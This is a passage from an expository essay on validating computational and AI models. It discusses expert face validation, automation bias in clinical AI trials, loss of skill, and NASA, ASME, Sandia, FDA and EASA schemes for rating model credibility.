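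It is less clear what it means if experts can't tell a model's output from the real thing. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built PARRY, a program that answered typed questions like a patient with paranoia. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter about the project, reports that they sent psychiatrists transcripts of two interviews, one with PARRY and one with a real patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 correctly identified the patient, about as many as would be expected from guessing. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

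The team then tested a version that ignored the questions and picked its replies at random. Only 34 of 69 psychiatrists could tell it from a patient. We therefore learn very little about a model when it passes this test. But psychiatrists did notice differences when asked to rate particular qualities of the replies. They rated PARRY worse than the patients at understanding language, and the random version worse still. Face validation seems to work better when experts answer specific questions.

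Climate scientists have a similar test, named after the physicist Tim Palmer, in which people compare simulated weather patterns with satellite images. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *DYAMOND* page shows a satellite image among ten detailed simulations of the same period and describes the satellite image as difficult to pick out. *The Fractal Nature of Clouds in Global Storm-Resolving Models* (2021) says this can be hard at first glance, but people can often identify the real image on closer inspection.

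A model that produces perfectly realistic clouds may still have the wrong physics, which could make it useless for predicting how clouds respond to warming. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) presents a program called STEAM that generates clouds from a random cascade of patterns, without solving the equations of fluid flow. With its best setting, STEAM matched the fractal shapes of clouds in satellite data at least as well as any alternative in the comparison.

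Checking whether a result has a sensible cause is more revealing. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tests eight learned climate models that receive only observed sea temperatures and sea ice. In most of them, the stratosphere cools over the decades, as it has in reality. The real cooling comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide and damage to the ozone layer, and the models receive no information about either. Comparing graphs would not reveal this problem, but experts who know the cause can see that the match gives no reason to trust the models in a future with different levels of carbon dioxide and ozone. One of the models also reproduces a regular cycle of stratospheric winds, but only for the years in its training data.

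### What doctors do with wrong advice

Most experts who use a finished model see one result at a time and must decide whether to accept it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors should not blindly follow even a reliable system, partly because they must weigh risks that the system doesn't settle. If it warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, some doctors will try to keep the baby safe by giving antibiotics immediately, while others will try to do so by waiting for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects.

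Doctors are also supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, each of whom read 50 mammograms and put them into standard categories of suspicion. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

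| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. They also rejected many correct suggestions. They were right on 82.3% of images when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would be right on 0.9 × 82.3 + 0.1 × 45.5, or about 79% of images, compared with 90% if they accepted every suggestion.

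The experiment had only five very experienced readers, and nobody's health depended on the answers. It also compared wrong suggestions only with right ones, not with no suggestion, so it doesn't show exactly how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused.

A larger trial, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, did include decisions made without AI. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. Each read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, overestimate the chance of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the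 participants also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73.0% unaided | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

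The biased model lowered doctors' accuracy by much more than the ordinary model raised it. The explanations highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have alerted doctors to the bias. But they recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. The doctors were judging written cases in an online survey. At the bedside, they would have more information and more reason to be careful, but less time.

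### Where people and models do better together

The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

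In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), while standard screening found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). With AI, false alarms were only slightly more common (1.5% of women compared with 1.4%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, but does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all diagnosed cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

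MASAI is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The system in MASAI was good, and at least part of the gain probably came from cancers that radiologists would have overlooked without it. The trial shows that radiologists working with the system get good results, but not how often they caught its mistakes. A hospital that installed a worse system could not count on its radiologists to correct the additional errors.

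Weather forecasters have a longer record of correcting models. In 2014 David Novak and colleagues reviewed two decades of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center. For heavy rain a day ahead, human forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% and on the European model by 5% to 15%. They also improved on temperature forecasts, especially when they made large changes. But they did not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble forecasts available at about the same time. So part of the forecasters' improvement came from correcting known biases, which a program could also do.

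In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four British companies. Managers' adjustments to the computer's forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments helped most, probably because managers made them when they knew something specific, such as an upcoming promotion. Small adjustments often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking.

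People don't always improve a model's output by reviewing it. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations or so. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI on their own, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

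### Loss of skill

Using a model could make doctors worse at a task, which is a problem if they need to be good at it to correct the model. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in 2025, from four Polish clinics that had begun using AI in colonoscopies. The system highlights possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

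Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, since doctors who are used to a prompt may search less carefully without one. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed at the clinics. One possible sign of this is that examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%, even though randomized trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier. Three months is also a fairly short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

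Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with skills closer to those needed to notice a computer's error: tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

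### When agreement is independent evidence

How much an expert's agreement should raise confidence in a model's result depends on how often the expert would have agreed with a wrong result. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists agreed with about 80% of correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave a wrong answer about 80% of the time. If nearly all of those wrong answers copied the suggestion, these radiologists were about as likely to agree with a wrong suggestion as with a correct one, so their agreement was little or no evidence that a suggestion was correct. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of correct suggestions and at most 55% of wrong ones, so they were at least about 1.5 times as likely to agree with a suggestion when it was correct.

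An expert who decides before seeing the model's answer can't copy it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore makes an expert's judgement more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

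Deciding first doesn't help if the expert and the model share a source of error. A doctor who learned from the same hospital records as the pneumonia network, and knew nothing else about asthma, might also have concluded that asthma protects people. A climate scientist who judges a model by the warming its developers tuned it to only repeats their work. Zhu and colleagues' ice-age test was more informative because the evidence came from a climate the developers had not used for tuning.

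## How engineers and regulators combine the evidence

Every kind of evidence about a model has gaps, so someone has to judge whether the tests, comparisons, track record and expert opinions together are enough for a particular use. Engineers and regulators have published several schemes for making this judgment. The schemes share the principle that a model needs more evidence when it has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

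The part about harm follows from the example of the man outside the bank, but the part about influence is less obvious. Suppose a program calculates the strength of a bracket. If a technician tests every bracket by pulling it in a machine, an error in the program wastes some metal, but if nobody tests the brackets, the same error could bring down an aircraft.

### Rating influence and harm

NASA wrote its standard for simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (7009B, 2024), rates a model's influence on a decision from 1 to 5. A model scores 5 if it is the only information available, and 1 if there is ample flight or test data for the real system. The standard also rates the consequence of a wrong decision on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, the last of which includes death and permanent disability.

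The two ratings place a model in one of 25 boxes on a grid. Models in the six red boxes clearly should meet all 43 of the standard's requirements. Managers and NASA's technical authority decide together about models in the nine yellow boxes. There is no pressing reason for models in the ten green boxes to follow the standard.

ASME published a similar scheme for medical devices, V&V 40, in 2018. Users often apply it with a smaller grid, which has three levels for each rating and gives a risk from 1 to 5. This grid gives a 3 both to a model with low influence on a serious decision and to a model that is the only basis for a trivial one. On NASA's grid, the first kind of model can be yellow while the second is green. NASA's version seems more sensible, because an error in a trivial decision does little harm even if nobody catches it.

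People can also manipulate the ratings. A company that wants to do less testing has a reason to claim that its model has little influence because clinical trials will follow. The claim may be true, but if the model determined which design went into the trials, it had more influence than the company admits.

### Three ways to score the evidence

Sandia National Laboratories has used its scheme, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, mainly for simulations of nuclear weapons. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) divide the evidence into six elements: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the analysis of uncertainty. Each gets a score from 0 to 3. A 0 means the team relied on little more than its own judgement, and a 3 means a formal assessment with independent review.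 Oberkampf and colleagues suggest giving managers who want a summary the lowest, average and highest scores together. The average alone can hide a serious weakness, since a model with five 3s and a 0 for validation still averages 2.5.

NASA's standard has eleven factors, each with a score from 0 to 4. Five concern how developers built the model, including their data, verification, validation and reviews. The other six concern a particular use of it, such as how closely the use resembles earlier ones and how well the analysts know the inputs. These are the levels for validation:

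| Score | What the model has to match |
|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its actual environment, over its full range of operation, for every output |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, for all the important outputs |
| 2 | A similar system, for at least some of the important outputs |
| 1 | No measurements, but the problem is clear and the model's concept suits it |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

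If a designer used the serpentine-inlet simulation for a new aircraft, the laboratory duct would probably count as a similar system, so the simulation would score 2. Even if the duct were the real system, the simulation could not score 3 for a designer who cared about peak distortion, because it underestimated the peaks.

A model can also receive a score by matching a more detailed model that already has that score. This is reasonable for a quick approximation of a slow simulation, but any mistake in the simulation carries over to the approximation.

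NASA's minimum condition for a match is that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurement overlap, so a more uncertain measurement makes the condition easier to meet, as under Coleman and Stern's method. Projects have to set their own criteria for a favourable comparison, and they can prevent this by also limiting the error.

ASME's scheme has 13 factors, according to a table in *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*. They cover verification, validation and how relevant the validation is to the intended use. For each factor, the team defines a series of levels and picks one that suits the risk. For the number of test samples, for example, the levels might be one, several, and enough for a statistical analysis.

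The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on this scheme in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its final guidance for manufacturers. The guidance adds kinds of evidence that ASME had mostly left aside, such as comparisons with animal and clinical data. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, Pras Pathmanathan, a scientist at the agency, explained that manufacturers should justify the adequacy of their evidence when they plan the work, so that the FDA can comment, and again when they have the results. The second justification requires clinical and engineering judgement. The guidance sets no general threshold for adequate evidence, and the agency decides case by case how much a submission needs.

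### One blood pump in two contexts of use

Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework*, applied ASME's scheme to a pump that moves blood with a spinning impeller. The fast flow can tear red blood cells, which is called haemolysis. The question was whether the pump would damage acceptably few cells. Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, give the usual formula for the damage:

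D = A × τ<sup>β</sup> × t<sup>α</sup>

Here τ is the shear stress on the blood and t is how long the stress lasts. Researchers fit the constants A, β and α to experiments, and the published values vary. With a commonly used β of about 2.4, a 10% error in the stress becomes a 26% error in the damage. A simulation can therefore predict the pump's pressure well but the blood damage poorly.

The same simulation has different jobs in the two contexts of use:

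| | Heart surgery | Support for a failing heart |
|---|---|---|
| What the pump does | Replaces the heart's pumping during a bypass operation | Assists the heart after the operation that implants it |
| What the simulation does | Finds the two operating conditions likely to damage most blood, which the team then tests | Also predicts the damage at two extreme conditions that nobody tests |
| How it affects the decision | Guides laboratory tests | Is the only evidence at the two untested conditions |

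For surgery, the simulation only has to rank the conditions correctly. If it overestimated the damage by 30% in every condition, the right conditions would still be chosen for laboratory testing. For a failing heart, the predicted amount of damage matters. Morrison and colleagues rated the simulation's influence as high in this second use. They also rated the consequence as high, because a patient whose pump damages too much blood might need another operation. Together, these ratings gave a risk of 5, the maximum.

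The second use required a lot of evidence. The team checked the haemolysis calculation against published benchmarks and estimated the grid error for both velocity and haemolysis. For validation, it used measurements of flow in a blood-like fluid and of haemolysis in pig or human blood, with five repeats at each of three conditions. The team also calculated how uncertainty in inputs such as flow rate and impeller speed affected the predictions. The limit for acceptable damage came from an approved pump.

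The damage was acceptable at the first tested condition, but at the other two the uncertainty was large enough that the damage might have exceeded the limit. Morrison and colleagues accepted the prediction for only one of the two untested conditions. A manufacturer in this position would need more evidence, perhaps from animal studies or a direct comparison with a pump already on the market.

The haemolysis results were hypothetical, so the example shows how to use the scheme but is not evidence that it works. The weakest step in the example was accepting a prediction for an untested condition. The team assumed that the simulation's error there would be similar to its error at the first tested condition, where the pump had done best. The National Research Council found no agreed method for justifying this kind of extrapolation.

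Goodin and Taskin describe another case, a simulation of blood flow in the heart's left ventricle after surgeons attach a pump. Designers wanted to know which pump speeds would provide enough blood while still letting the aortic valve open fully. The modellers rated the model's influence as low, because animal and clinical trials would follow, and the consequence as high, because a permanently closed valve can lead to clots or death. Together these ratings gave a medium risk of 3, and the model met or exceeded the target for medium-risk uses. But it agreed least well with experiments at high pump speed, where the valve is most likely to stay closed because the pump draws more blood away from it. A designer who checked only whether the model met its target could miss this.

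### Adapting the schemes to learned models

The FDA's device guidance excludes models that consist only of machine learning. Many of ASME's factors would not apply to such models anyway, because an image classifier, for example, has no grid to refine or equations to solve.

In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support decisions about drugs. *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) lists its seven steps. The company defines the question, the context of use and the risk, plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The law firm Troutman (2025) describes an example from the draft in which a company uses a model to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. The model has less influence if staff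 also measure a sample of vials by hand than if the company relies on the model alone to decide which vials to sell.

In its draft guidance, the FDA also asks for a plan to monitor a model throughout its use, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use*. Learned models need monitoring because retraining can change what they do, and the patients may change even without retraining.

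The FDA's AI guidance was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. NASA has moved further with its own standard, adding guidance on applying it to AI models in the 2025 revision of the accompanying handbook.

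The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general guidance to particular areas of aviation. Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. EASA's alternative, developed in earlier concept papers, is "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. As in NASA's approach, how much they must do depends on how much authority the system has and how serious a failure would be.

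Data that cover the stated conditions would probably have prevented the climate network's failure in warmer seas, or at least let its users anticipate it. But they would not reveal a misleading clue present throughout the data, such as the difference between police portraits and portraits from company websites.

### What published studies report

Many researchers report much less evidence than these schemes require. In 2009 Brian Heath, Raymond Hill and Frank Ciarallo surveyed 279 articles about agent-based models, which simulate individual people, animals or firms. They considered a model completely validated if both its concept and its output had been checked, and about 65% of the models did not meet that standard. The articles date from 1998 to 2008, so current practice may differ.

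Surveys of medical AI have found similar gaps. Dong Wook Kim and colleagues examined 516 studies, all published in 2018, of programs that diagnose disease from images. Only 31 (6%) tested the program on data from a different source than its training data. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorized and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%).

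These percentages measure different things, so they cannot show whether people who build simulations or people who build machine learning models have better habits. They also reflect only what people published. A manufacturer may have given the FDA confidential test results, and a modeller may have checked the code without mentioning it. But readers who see no evidence cannot tell whether a team was careful.

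### Whether a high score means an accurate model

The schemes mostly score how much work people did and how well they did it. According to *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Sandia's scheme does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application. A team could refine its grid, measure every input, bring in independent reviewers and find that its model is off by 40%. The team would deserve high scores for most elements, but the model would be unsuitable for an application that needs an error below 10%.

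No published study seems to have properly tested whether teams with higher scores tend to have more accurate models. Organizers of a blind trial could have independent reviewers score each team's evidence before anyone sees the measurements, then check whether higher-scoring teams made smaller errors. Sandia is well placed to do this because it has both a scoring scheme and a series of blind trials. With 21 independent teams, the correlation between scores and accuracy would have to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the organizers might need to combine several trials.

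The evidence for scoring schemes is so far indirect. Some practices that earn points do reveal errors. For example, testers found mistakes in Premo by using manufactured solutions. In Sandia's third fracture trial, the teams with the best force predictions had calibrated carefully and used small elements. Elaborate statistical methods did not reliably help, although a scheme might well reward a team for using them.

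Scores also depend on who gives them. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call Sandia's scheme an expert elicitation tool, so it has the weaknesses of expert judgement. Two reviewers might disagree about whether a laboratory duct is "sufficiently similar" to an aircraft's inlet. Worked examples would help reviewers, and the FDA acknowledges in *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025) that its guidance needs more examples for specific types of model.

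A team can also comply with a scheme without producing much evidence. NASA's software engineering handbook discusses six requirements from an earlier version of standard 7009, all of which called for documentation but no particular activity. A team that had done nothing could comply by saying so in writing. Such a record is still useful, because a manager who reads "no validation" knows where the risk is. But somebody who learns only that the team complied might assume that it had tested the model.

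### Weighing evidence that conflicts

NASA advises against combining a model's scores for different factors, which it regards as largely independent. Keeping the scores separate prevents excellent paperwork from offsetting poor validation, but it also leaves managers with eleven scores and no rule for deciding what to do when some are high and others low. For example, a model might pass every code test and match most experiments, while an experienced engineer thinks it leaves out an important process.

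A statistician could quantify such a conflict. If a successful blind prediction is 4.5 times as likely with a good model as with a bad one, and the engineer's objection is three times as likely with a bad model as with a good one, together they multiply the odds that the model is good by 4.5 ÷ 3, or 1.5, assuming the two are independent. The schemes don't require this calculation, probably because people rarely know the numbers, but even rough guesses could show a manager which disagreement matters most.

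*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* notes that deciding whether a model is sufficiently validated is often subjective, and suggests a more objective test for some cases. Engineers compare the model's error with the distance between its prediction and the level at which harm begins. Suppose a simulation predicts a shear stress of 100 pascals in a device, but the measured value is 120. If blood damage begins at 300 pascals, the error of 20 is small compared with the margin of 200, and even a much less accurate model could support the decision. If damage begins at 125, the same error is almost as large as the margin of 25, so the engineers would need a better model or a device with lower stress.

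This test can settle some conflicts. If the engineer who raised the objection thinks the missing process could add at most 30 pascals, a margin of 200 pascals is enough to cover it. The objection is serious if nobody can say how much the process would add.

### What certification would require

Most people who rely on a model can't do any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify systems. A certifier needs staff who know how such systems tend to fail to study a system's construction model and test results. It also needs legal power or contracts to get this information from developers, who may regard it as a trade secret.

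A certificate would also have to name the users and conditions it covers. The certifier of Schmidt and Blatt's rescue robot would have to test it with inexperienced police officers, and either warn them about the radiation map or require training. A certificate for exploring an empty warehouse should not automatically cover a bomb laboratory, because the stakes differ.

FDA review already works somewhat like this, since the agency considers a device for a stated use and can ask for more evidence. But users who rely on a certificate have to trust the certifier, and they have less reason to do so if they can't find out what it examined. Doctors know that the FDA authorized the 226 devices without published clinical validation data, but not how those devices performed on patients. Certifiers could reduce surprises like the one with Epic's sepsis model by publishing the test results and details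 of the patients, so that a hospital could compare those patients with its own before switching the system on.
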